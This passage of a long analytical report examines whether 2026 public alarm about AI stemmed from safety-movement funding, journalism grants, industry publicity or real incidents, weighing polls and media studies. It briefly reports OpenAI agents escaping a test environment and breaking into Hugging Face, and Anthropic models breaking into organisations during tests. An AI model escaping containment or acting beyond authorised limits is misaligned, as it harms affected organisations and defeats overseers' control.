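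Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports another of Sacks's charges, that companies issue the warnings as a strategy to win regulation that would suit them. This is hard to reconcile with the first charge, because a company that exaggerates danger to burden its competitors acts from self-interest, while a donor who gives away a fortune out of fear of extinction acts from belief. Moskovitz is a fair target for both suspicions, since he gave to safety groups and also invested in Anthropic. According to Forbes India, he and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake, worth an estimated $500 million, into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, partly to avoid appearing to have a conflict of interest.

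#### The White House memo

The dispute reached the US government in September 2026. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported an effort by Trump's allies to make Dario Amodei the face of AI "doomerism". A memo circulating in the White House that week described effective altruism as a catastrophist, globalist and cult-like ideology at odds with the president's economic agenda, according to an Axios account relayed in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026). According to Khaleej Times, the memo also accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families", a reference to grants for animal welfare. At about the same time, the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not Effective Altruism".

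These are complaints about the movement's values, and the quoted passages contain no evidence about AI. Critics of the administration reversed the distraction argument, telling Forlini that the attack was itself a distraction from growing public concern. They don't appear to have tested this claim either.

Effective altruism's donors also have critics on the left. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* argues that the philosophy appeals to billionaires because it presents great wealth as a step towards doing good. The White House sees the same donors as enemies of American industry. Both may be partly right about the donors' motives, but neither has shown that the grants led people to beliefs they would not otherwise hold.

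The donors' history suggests that concern about AI risk often came before the funding. Moskovitz and Tuna gave $1 million to the Future of Life Institute a decade ago, when the field barely existed, and Tallinn became worried about AI after reading Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays. Earlier advocacy had persuaded these donors, who then paid for more of it. Their money could therefore have strengthened concern about AI risk without being its original cause.

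Opponents of AI regulation also have money. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and their firm gave $50 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes rules it thinks would unduly delay AI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave it another $25 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). These gifts total more than everything Tallinn gave in 2024, and they fund efforts to influence elections in at least 48 congressional races, not laboratory research. Supporters of regulation have political money too, including $20 million that Anthropic gave to Public First Action in February 2026.

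Reuters adds that the Brockmans reportedly withdrew a promise of a further $25 million. Charlie Blaettler, whose group Guardrails Alliance opposes Leading the Future, says that some industry leaders now pay lip service to regulation because they have seen where public opinion is. He is a rival, and the Brockmans have not explained their decision, but if he is right about them, public opinion led them to withdraw the promise.

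## News coverage and paid publicity

Leading the Future is one of several groups that spend money on what people read and watch about AI. Knowing what the news already contained helps us judge how much this spending matters.

### What AI news is about

For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI published by 168 outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify 16,312 articles that described a harm and to sort the harms into categories. An article could count under more than one category.

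| Kind of harm | Share of articles describing a harm | Share of all AI articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal, such as job loss and election deception | 50.6% | 19.3% |
| Legal, such as privacy breaches and discrimination | 32.9% | 12.5% |
| Cognitive, such as overreliance on AI | 14.2% | 5.4% |
| Unsafe content, such as child abuse images | 8.3% | 3.2% |
| Existential | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| Environmental | 1.9% | 0.7% |

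(The last column spreads the same counts over all 42,853 articles.)

Only about one in 36 AI articles raised an existential danger, even though that category included loss of control over AI. GPT-4o labelled the articles, and in some categories more than a third of its labels were wrong by the standard of two human coders. But even if the existential count were off by a factor of two in either direction, the share would be between 1.4% and 5.5%. A bigger worry is that the researchers couldn't download most of the articles they found, often because of paywalls, so coverage in the papers that officials and investors pay to read may have been different.

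The choice of categories also affects the results. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same three researchers used another scheme to sort harms reported in six countries. They placed 20% of the American articles under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which covers both human extinction and chatbots with weak guardrails. Right-leaning outlets mostly wrote about extinction, and left-leaning outlets about guardrails. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1% of right-leaning outlets' articles and 24.9% of left-leaning outlets'. This was partly because right-leaning outlets complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives, which is probably not what people have in mind when they ask for more coverage of algorithmic bias.

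These figures are dated and pool almost three years, so they can't show what ChatGPT or the open letters of 2023 changed. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) compared coverage before and after ChatGPT's release, and they point out that a topic's share can fall while its volume rises. Suppose a newspaper runs ten AI articles a month, one about extinction, and later runs sixty, three about extinction. The share has halved, but an ordinary reader is three times as likely to come across the subject. Critics who remember many extinction stories and defenders who cite their small share of AI coverage could therefore both be right.

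Sweden offers a small test of the letters' effect. Max Tegmark, the Swedish physicist behind the letter that asked for a six-month pause, sometimes appears in the national media there as an expert. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) found 74 opinion pieces on AI in Swedish newspapers between 2000 and October 2023. Of these, 31 were about short-term risks, 11 about long-term or existential risks, and 32 about no risk. After ChatGPT's release, pieces on short-term risk increased most, while those on long-term risk rose modestly. So the letters did not make the Swedish debate mainly about extinction. The sample is small, and the researchers divided the pieces among three readers, so we don't know how often two readers would have agreed.

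One mathematician contributed to four of the 11 pieces on long-term risk. In a small country, a single persistent advocate can evidently supply a large part of a debate. None of the computer scientists in the sample wrote about long-term risk.

Concern about losing control of AI was growing in the New York Times before ChatGPT, according to an analysis of 30 years of its coverage cited in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026). The analysis also found hope for AI's use in medicine.

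#### Gloomy news in general

Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, asked whether North American newspapers are more negative about AI than about other subjects. Their 8,924 AI articles run only to September 2024. They used two language models to rate each article's tone and identify its "moral", the lesson a reader would take from it. In North America, 33.1% of AI articles were negative, compared with roughly 13 to 15% in China, India and the Middle East. But 40.8% of the North American comparison articles, which weren't about AI, were also negative, so AI received somewhat more favourable coverage than other subjects.

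The comparison articles came from the same search for "AI" and either mention AI in passing or matched by accident, as with Air India, so they aren't a random sample of the news. Piper and Pearman also found that North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral, and that the gap shrank to 5 points once they adjusted for tone. That adjustment may remove too much, because a warning about AI itself makes an article's tone more negative. The simple comparison with other news is more convincing, and it counts against the idea that donors had bought an unusually hostile press by 2024.

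Newer studies mostly measure tone. Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) reports that 47% of 498 articles about AI in Danish companies were positive and 32% neutral. Marketing-Interactive's *Media optimism anchors global AI narrative despite gap in public trust* cites figures from the media-monitoring firm CARMA showing that 57% of AI coverage worldwide was optimistic. CARMA's next study, *Perceptions of AI* (2026), covers 6,006 articles and describes a shift from AI as a productivity tool to AI as strategic infrastructure. Its coverage period ends in June 2026, just before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

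### How a warning becomes news

A scientist's long-held belief that AI could kill everyone becomes news only when something happens, such as the release of an open letter. The organisers choose the date, write the text and recruit the signatories, which gives them more control than they will have at any later step. The Center for AI Safety's statement was one sentence long, so a reporter could quote all of it and spend the rest of the article on who had signed. Once a letter is out, editors decide whether to run the story and whom to ask for a reply.

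When a story is based on a laboratory's report, the company has the most influence over it. The company chooses what to test, when to publish and which reporters to brief, and reporters can rarely repeat the test. *Disappointment or hype?*, a study of three American dailies, found generally cautious coverage, but a more positive tone when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. An advocate can therefore change a story by being available to comment as an outside expert. Ryazanov and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, a larger share of mentions of AI came in sentences with quotations and comments, which suggests that being available to comment has become more valuable.

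Safety advocates aren't reporters' main sources, however. In the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Rasmus Kleis Nielsen cites a review of 30 studies, which found that coverage largely evaluated AI positively and framed it in economic terms. Nielsen adds that industry sources tend to lead the coverage and that journalists often accept their claims about what AI will be able to do.

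A resignation persuades reporters because the speaker gives something up. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google, headlines called him the "Godfather of AI", and Columbia Journalism Review lists one of those headlines among its examples of alarming coverage. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that, according to the newsletter Obsolete, drew more than 100 million views on X in a day. He reached most of those people before any editor had decided whether to cover the story. Campaigners can help a departing employee find an audience, though they can't make anyone resign. Palisade Research, a safety group, has published interviews with current and former AI lab staff about existential risk.

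Journalists' own judgement also shapes coverage. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* reports that Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the critic who mapped the safety movement's donors, asked prominent AI reporters why their coverage was so extreme. One replied that people don't see every transformative technology as an existential risk, and that AI was different.

Giving a reporter months to find a story that nobody has announced is the most expensive way to get one. Few newsrooms can afford this now, so a donor's money makes more difference at this step than at the others.

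### The Tarbell Center

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit in San Francisco, places fellows in newsrooms and pays their salaries. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* lists Bloomberg, TIME, the Guardian and NBC News among the hosts, and counts seven fellows in the 2024 class and 16 in the 2025 class. Tarbell names Coefficient Giving as its largest donor. The Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have each given between $100,000 and $1 million. Tarbell also publishes Transformer, an AI policy newsletter that gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, according to its *Editorial standards and ethics*.

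Tarbell's grants pay for individual stories. *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting* (Roush, 2026) describes a round of grants worth $1,000 to $20,000 per project in six areas, including AI companies, government and military use, labour and China. Extinction was not one of the six, though a reporter covering a company's safety tests could easily discuss it.

The Center says that its donors have no editorial control, that host newsrooms and fellows decide what to publish, and that it picks fellows for journalistic skill and understanding of AI rather than ideology. Funded articles carry a line naming Tarbell. Experienced journalists judge the grant applications, and Creative Writing News names five of them, including an editor at the Wall Street Journal and Shakeel Hashim, who edits Transformer. Hashim's role makes the panel less independent of Tarbell than the Center's description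 suggests.

#### The charge of bought coverage

Dossier makes the charge most angrily in *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, which is named after the average grant per article. It calls Tarbell an "influence operation", and its one good argument is that Tarbell doesn't need to edit anyone's copy, because choosing which reporters to pay affects which stories exist. Tarbell's own fundraising on the grant-making site Manifund supports this. It told donors that without intervention newsrooms would probably fail to cover AI "with the urgency required", which would lead donors to expect their money to change the news.

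The choice of topics matters even if every article is accurate. Bruinsma and colleagues cite Swedish research in which issues that got more news coverage tended to seem more important to the public over time.

The Washington Examiner reviewed the 2025 fellows' published work and found many stories on AI safety and regulation. But its examples are mostly about immediate harms: chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, cheating, bigotry, and the electricity that data centres use. If donors who fear extinction were paying for coverage of extinction, these examples contain little of it. The Examiner says that these angles are popular with safety advocates, which is true, but many other people favour them too. It gives no figures for AI reporters whom Tarbell didn't pay, so readers can't tell whether the fellows' coverage was unusual.

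No published study seems to compare funded with unfunded coverage, but Tarbell has the records for a good one. Its judges have to rank applications, and those just above and just below the cut-off must be very similar. A researcher could compare what both groups published over the next year, including the topics, the people they quoted and the corrections. If the winners wrote more about catastrophic risk than the near-winners, the grant probably caused the difference. If they didn't, but both groups wrote more about it than other AI reporters, Tarbell would be attracting people already interested in it.

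There are also few fellows. In their second study, which covered six countries, Allaham and colleagues found 178,172 AI articles on recognised news sites over 34 months, or about 5,200 a month. Sixteen fellows writing ten articles each would add 160, about 3% of one month's total. But the fellows work at prominent outlets, and one exclusive can lead to dozens of articles elsewhere.

One such exclusive, published by NBC News in late 2025, reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to non-profits that criticised it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) revealed that OpenAI had privately complained to NBC that Tarbell paid the story's author. The company pointed out that Tarbell got money from the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story, a connection NBC had disclosed. OpenAI objected to the funding, not the reporting, so its complaint is not evidence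 that the story was wrong. Still, an editor could reasonably have assigned the story to someone else.

OpenAI also pays for journalism. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) reports a further $5 million, plus $3 million in technology credits, for the American Journalism Project. At Tarbell's average cost per article, $5 million would pay for about 650 articles. OpenAI also bought TBPN, a daily technology talk show, for a reported "low hundreds of millions", according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem* (2026). If Tarbell's donors compromise the reporters it pays, OpenAI's ownership of TBPN is at least as worrying, because OpenAI is one of the show's main subjects.

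### Build American AI

Build American AI is a non-profit sister organisation of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums) whose donors include Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans. According to Obsolete, Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED in May 2026 that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread the non-profit's message that China's rise in AI was a threat. She knew of the deals because she had been offered one. A staff member at SM4, the agency running the campaign, said the aim was to shift public debate subtly by presenting Chinese AI as a serious risk to Americans' safety and well-being.

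This is risk advocacy of the same general kind as a warning about extinction, and the price is close to Tarbell's average of $7,600. But the influencer is told what to conclude when offered the money, whereas a Tarbell reporter can write a story that the donors dislike, and an editor outside Tarbell decides whether to run it.

Obsolete also describes tactics that are harder to defend. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an industry watchdog, found that Build American AI had paid a contractor whose AI-generated "journalists" smeared critics of the industry. Leading the Future replied that an outside vendor had used the platform without its knowledge, and that it had ended the contract. Lorenz and Johnston later connected Build American AI to two accounts on X that posed as opponents. One was called "Doomers are dumb", and the other, "John Doomer", posted an image of an assault rifle in response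 to a warning about AI. If the connection is right, someone on the industry's side was faking the kind of extremism that the industry was complaining about.

OpenAI says it has no affiliation with either group and has given them no money or other support. Greg Brockman says he donates in a personal capacity. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, helped set up Leading the Future but told WIRED he has no part in its daily operations. Build American AI's director, Nathan Leamer, called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a Transformer reporter. OpenAI again denied this. Obsolete's author has a book about the industry coming out and Transformer belongs to Tarbell, so both have reasons to pursue this story. Bank records would settle whether OpenAI paid, but not how much influence Brockman's and Lehane's positions give the company over the groups, or how much influence the groups have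 over Congress.

Nobody has shown that either the China videos or Tarbell's articles changed minds. In polling by David Shor that TheZvi quotes, large majorities in both parties supported immediate government action on AI even after a reminder of the risk from China. This is a hint that the video campaign failed, but not proof, because a reminder in a survey is much weaker than months of videos.

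### Is extinction talk a sales pitch?

Companies could also get publicity by warning about themselves. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) is the fullest recent statement of this suspicion. Kayser-Bril is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates the harm that automated decisions already do. He begins with the tobacco executives who met in New York in 1953 and agreed to answer evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies do the reverse, talking up a future catastrophe so that present harms look small and only the makers of the technology seem able to control it.

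Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023, Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause, but none of them paused. European politicians were then negotiating the AI Act, which dealt with documented problems such as discrimination. In September, Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction statement's words and, moments later, praised the voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States. Within months, Kayser-Bril says, she was pushing to weaken much of the Act.

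Musk is Kayser-Bril's best example, since he had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, that same March. But the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic didn't sign the pause letter, so it can't have been their joint plan. The final AI Act also put new duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, which is an odd result for a strategy meant to protect those companies. Kayser-Bril also overstates how new the warnings were when he says official documents from years such as 2016 never listed societal collapse among AI's risks. The White House's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, from October 2016, mentioned human extinction, though it concluded that such fears should have little effect on current policy.

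Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and went along with it than that they conspired. This explanation is much easier to believe but also harder to test, because an executive who is sincerely afraid might behave the same way.

TheZvi replied that companies promoting fear would not discourage their own staff from voicing it. Palisade's interviews now give this reply slightly more support, because most of the people interviewed had already left their laboratories. TheZvi attributes this to cultural pressure and sometimes a lack of permission, especially at Anthropic. Former employees could also be overrepresented partly because the most worried employees are the most likely to leave.

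The industry's spending is better evidence. Build American AI paid for messages promoting fear of China, and Leading the Future's donors fund opposition to regulation. In Bruinsma and colleagues' sample, only one of the 15 opinion pieces by people from industry concerned long-term risk. If warnings of extinction were the industry's preferred marketing, somebody should be paying influencers to spread them. This evidence counts against the idea that the whole industry shares such a strategy, but not against the idea that one company uses the warnings to stand out from its rivals.

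Anthropic is the obvious example of a company that might gain publicity by emphasising safety, but this hasn't worked very well in the press. CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, based on 12,000 articles from 2025, puts Anthropic's share of the coverage of AI companies at 4% and OpenAI's at 22%. The tone of Anthropic's coverage was not substantially better than that of other major companies. A reputation for caution could still attract researchers, or a bank that wants a careful supplier, and they may matter more than newspaper readers.

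To decide between the explanations, we would need to know what AI executives say in private. Historians can describe the tobacco companies' strategy confidently because lawsuits forced the companies to release their internal papers. For AI, the most useful documents would be private estimates of the danger and plans for when to mention it. If an executive told the Senate that extinction was a serious possibility but told his board that it was nonsense, that would show the public warning was marketing.

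Little private evidence has become public, but what there is suggests that Sam Altman's fear of AI was sincere, at least at first. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he asked Elon Musk, in an email later disclosed in litigation, whether anybody could stop humanity from developing AI. He had no AI product to sell then. He therefore probably did not invent the fear in 2023, though he may have chosen his moments to repeat it.

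Even without leaked documents, a researcher could test why executives issue warnings when they do by comparing the dates of the warnings with those of funding rounds, votes on AI bills and worrying test results. If warnings cluster before votes and funding rounds, that would support Kayser-Bril. Warnings that follow bad test results, even when they delay a product, would support the companies. The researcher would have to separate these patterns carefully, because a company often tests a new model, releases it and raises money in the same few months.

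## Incidents, warnings and opinion in 2026

Within about two months in the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into a company's computers, employees of AI companies warned of worse to come, and reporters covered both heavily. To judge whether the public responded to the break-in or to the warnings, we need to know the order of events and what people believed beforehand.

### From the break-in to Amodei's essay

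In mid-July OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, could attack computer systems. Some agents escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed a break-in. On 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably done it, and the public learned of this the next day.

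On 23 July Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, citing the incident. The same day Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced an amended version of the FRONTIER Act. On 28 July about 1,300 employees of leading American AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI development.

On 26 August, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page investigation. METR measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research studies how to keep them under control. METR reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

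Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. According to Obsolete, he wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology might kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Four days later, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which urged the government and the companies to work together to limit the speed of development. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed it within hours.

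### Opinion before and after the break-in

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) collected five American surveys for the website Our World in Data. He left out polls of people who sign up online to answer surveys, because these can be badly wrong. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while Pew found 3% with a random sample.

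The table below shows four of Roser's surveys, a July poll from YouGov (2026) and three September polls. The September polls come from The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). YouGov used the kind of panel that Roser avoids.

| Interviews | Pollster | Adults | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
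| 19–23 March | Quinnipiac | 1,397 | 55% expected AI to do more harm, 34% more good |
| 4–11 May | Gallup | 3,270 | 9% had a positive view |
| 22–28 June | Pew | 3,488 | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited |
| 25–27 July | YouGov | 1,559 | 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly |
| 13–15 September | Public First for Politico | 2,064 | 48% wanted a pause, 31% did not |
| 17–20 September | Ipsos for Reuters | 1,277 | 39% saw a negative effect on society, 11% a positive one |
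| 24–28 September | AP-NORC | 2,140 | 64% thought AI was developing too quickly |
| 9–13 October | Ipsos for ABC and the Washington Post | 2,545 | 57% called AI bad for society, 42% good |

Americans were already pessimistic about AI before July. Pew asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The concerned outnumbered the excited by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in June 2026, so the events of July cannot explain the change. But Pew published the June figures on 16 September, four days after Amodei's essay, and readers could easily have mistaken an eleven-week-old result for a reaction to it.

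RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 59% of respondents to a Fox News poll in January said AI was developing too fast. YouGov found 63% in late July, after OpenAI's part in the break-in became public but before the employees' letter. AP-NORC found 64% in late September, after the letter, METR's report, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. The pollsters recruit people differently, which can shift a result by more than the one-point difference between the last two polls.

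The parties may also have diverged while the total held steady. Between the July and September polls, the share of Democrats who thought AI was moving too fast rose from 68% to 76%, while the Republican share went from 56% to 54%. This could again be a difference between pollsters, but it would also fit with Republicans having listened to a president who dismissed the warnings.

Repeating one question with the same method gives a better comparison. Ipsos found that the share who saw a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, a change that chance alone could produce with samples of about 1,300. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) reports a recovery. In its September poll, 42% viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably, but on 1–5 October the figures were 46% and 45%. If each poll had about a thousand respondents,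 that swing is slightly larger than chance would usually produce. Any effect the September warnings had on AI's image may therefore have faded within weeks.

#### Fear of extinction

Poll results on human extinction vary widely with the question asked. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Roser reads this as 73% believing there is such a risk, but people can be concerned about an outcome they think very unlikely. In Politico's poll, 37% called the risk of AI destroying humanity significant or almost certain. In the October poll for ABC, described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33% saw a high risk of extinction.

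Far more people in the ABC poll, 73%, saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computers. Similarly, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and Quinnipiac both found more worry about people misusing AI than about AI harming people on its own. Coxon had warned mainly that AI could kill everyone, so extinction should have ranked higher if the public had simply absorbed his message. Fear of hacking is closer to what happened at Hugging Face, although Americans had plenty of reasons to fear hackers before 2026.

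YouGov's polls provide the longest comparison. On 3 April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults said they were very or somewhat concerned about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" (YouGov, 2023). YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* finds that between 2023 and September 2026 the share rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and fell from 45% to 44% among conservatives. The news was the same for both groups, so the facts alone can't explain why concern rose only among liberals. The 2023 figure can't be treated as a baseline free of campaigning, because YouGov asked the question within two weeks of the open letter that called for a six-month pause.

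### David Shor's one-week rise

In Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines 5.14.26* (2026), 1% of 1,500 likely voters in contested congressional districts named AI as the top priority for Congress.

David Shor, who runs the polling firm Blue Rose Research, later reported that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year. AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. Both rises may have been small, since the comparison shows only that they were equal.

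Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), published on 8 October, offers a rough check on the ranking. In it, 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, which put AI 11th of 16 issues, just behind gun policy and ahead of climate policy. That supports Shor's description of AI as a middling issue, but it can't confirm the sudden rise because Pew doesn't compare the figure with an earlier one for AI. Shor's post, as TheZvi quotes it, also lacks the interview dates, sample size and question wording needed to check the claim.

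AI was gaining importance as an issue before the break-in, for reasons that had little to do with donors who fear extinction. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reported that Shor's firm had already found that AI was quickly becoming an important issue. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) described voters who feared that AI would be used against them in a rigged economy. In it, 79% worried that the government had no plan for whole industries being displaced.

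TheZvi believes that people were reacting to events, but he also describes Coxon's resignation as the tipping point. If Shor meant the week after the resignation, then AI's importance rose fastest just after a warning, and seven weeks after the public learned that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

Focus groups and polling also suggest that much of the public learned about the break-in from the people warning about it. Most participants in Engagious' August focus groups had never heard of the break-in. By 20 September, 69% of the people Ipsos questioned said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. However, focus groups are small, and people overstate how closely they follow the news.

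In June, a participant in a discussion for The Argument, the magazine that published Jain's poll, worried that only a crisis would make voters care about AI. A crisis came the next month, but it apparently also needed publicity to have that effect.

### The charge of a planned campaign

The Stanford Review, a student newspaper that the investor Peter Thiel co-founded, argues that effective altruists planned that publicity. It accepts that the break-in was a standalone incident but alleges that they exploited it. This is the most detailed version of the "Doomer Industrial Complex" charge about events in 2026.

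Most of the evidence concerns connections between people. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise *Pacing the Frontier*, and the newspaper traces their leaders or donors to effective altruism. It also traces such links for METR and Redwood, and reports which people had married, dated or shared a house.

Links like these would exist with or without a plan, because AI safety is a small field with few large donors. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the network coordinated the reaction. The newspaper would certainly find shared donors and friends if there was coordination, and would have, say, a 90% chance of finding them if there wasn't. Finding them should then raise the reader's estimate to only about 22%.

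Some of the links are even weaker. The newspaper ties one of Guidelight's leaders to the movement through the Roots of Progress Institute, but the institute promotes technological progress, so the tie is weak evidence of a plan to slow AI. The newspaper also reports that Anthropic ranks first among Obernolte's campaign contributors and second among Lieu's. Both men led the House task force on AI in 2024, which could explain both the donations and the bills.

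The timing of Coxon's announcement is better evidence. His account on X was less than a week old and had no followers. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted, so he had certainly arranged his publicity beforehand. Within 15 minutes of the post, three accounts had shared it, including those of Encode's general counsel and Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes scenarios of AI disaster. The interview might have alerted their owners, but somebody may well have told them in advance.

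That is normal for a person with something to announce, and it explains the first 15 minutes much better than it explains the 175 million views that followed. Obsolete argues that no fake grassroots campaign could reach so many people, because if one could, the industry, which was paying influencers, would have a better image. This goes too far the other way, since campaigners can organise the launch of a message that people then share because it frightens them.

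The organisers had the 1,300 signatures within a week of the disclosure, which suggests either that they had started earlier or that many employees were ready to sign.

TheZvi has better evidence of influence than the newspaper does. Before the break-in, Representative Greg Casar had come to believe in existential risk by reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After Coxon resigned, Nate Soares, the book's co-author, went to Washington to meet one representative, and about six came to question him. This was open, ordinary persuasion, but it suggests that years of advocacy affected how some lawmakers understood the incident.

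To show that coordination caused the reaction, a critic would need messages from before 8 September in which the organisers planned the sequence. The critic would also have to show that reporters, lawmakers and voters would have reacted much less without the coordination. The endorsements of Amodei's essay make that case harder to prove, because Musk, for one, doesn't depend on effective altruist donors.

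### Who brought the incidents to light

The victim disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI confirmed its part although this embarrassed the company. METR and Redwood published their findings five weeks later. The evidence that the break-in happened therefore doesn't depend on effective altruists' word. Safety groups didn't discover this incident; if they had discovered every one, it would be reasonable to suspect them of finding what they were paid to find. The outside account of how the agents cooperated does come from inside the network, but OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day.

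Two other cases came to light in different ways. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, the Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic has old ties to effective altruism, but admitting to a break-in is an unlikely way to promote a product. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, itself discovered the unauthorised actions in its cyber test. No rival company exposed any of the three cases.

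A count of incidents by disclosure date would show a burst in late July, although the break-ins that Anthropic reported went back to April. If companies searched their old records because of the Hugging Face news, this is another example of the detection effect. The incidents were real, but they may not have become more frequent as news coverage increased.

### The division in the White House

Several senior officials in the Trump administration became alarmed about AI, which is informative because the administration is hostile to effective altruism. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal report, describes how officials realised in the spring that Anthropic's Mythos model could help to carry out cyberattacks. One of them called it a "red flashing light". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried that such attacks could wreak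 havoc on US banks.

The administration had spent months preparing an order to put AI models through an extended government review. In May David Sacks persuaded Trump to scrap it, which surprised and annoyed Bessent and Susie Wiles, the chief of staff. They later got Trump to sign a shorter version. The break-in in July also raised the fear that models could get out of control.

Bessent's worry about banks predated the Hugging Face disclosure by about two months and Coxon's resignation by almost four, so the September publicity can't have caused it. But his worry wasn't wholly independent of the companies, because Anthropic had built Mythos and the White House had consulted industry executives on the order. The National Security Agency and the Central Intelligence Agency have since taken part in some of the White House's evaluations. Their findings would be much better evidence than any executive's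 warning, but the public hasn't seen them.

Trump remained unconvinced by the warnings, which he has called a "hoax". On 14 September he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. Vice President JD Vance said that companies begging for regulation felt to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse". That suspicion is reasonable, since a large company can often afford to comply with rules that would ruin a small one.

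But "hoax" conflates the break-in with the claim that AI could kill everyone. The break-in was real, since both the company that suffered it and the company that caused it agree that it happened. The claim that AI could kill everyone is a forecast, and the break-in makes it somewhat easier to believe but does not come close to proving it.

People who told Trump to leave the industry alone had interests as well. Sacks's firm holds stakes in many AI companies, and some of his colleagues privately looked into whether he could profit from blocking regulation. Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Musk lobbied Trump against an industry-funded regulator that would have overseen their own companies. They feared it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Much of the Journal's account comes from unnamed people, who may have wanted to make Sacks look bad. But it shows officials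 disagreeing about the same incidents for reasons that have little to do with who funds AI safety.

### What the dates can show

Dates can rule out some explanations. Coxon's resignation didn't cause the souring of opinion that Pew measured in June, and *Pacing the Frontier* didn't cause the bills that preceded it. But when an incident, a warning and the coverage of both arrive within weeks, dates alone can't show how much each contributed to the later change.

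Part of the problem is that the polls are too small. If opinion is about evenly split, a pollster needs roughly 4,400 people before an event and 4,400 after it to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a three-point change. AP-NORC's sample was about half that. To separate the effect of Coxon's resignation from that of Amodei's essay, a pollster would have had to interview 4,400 people in the four days between them.

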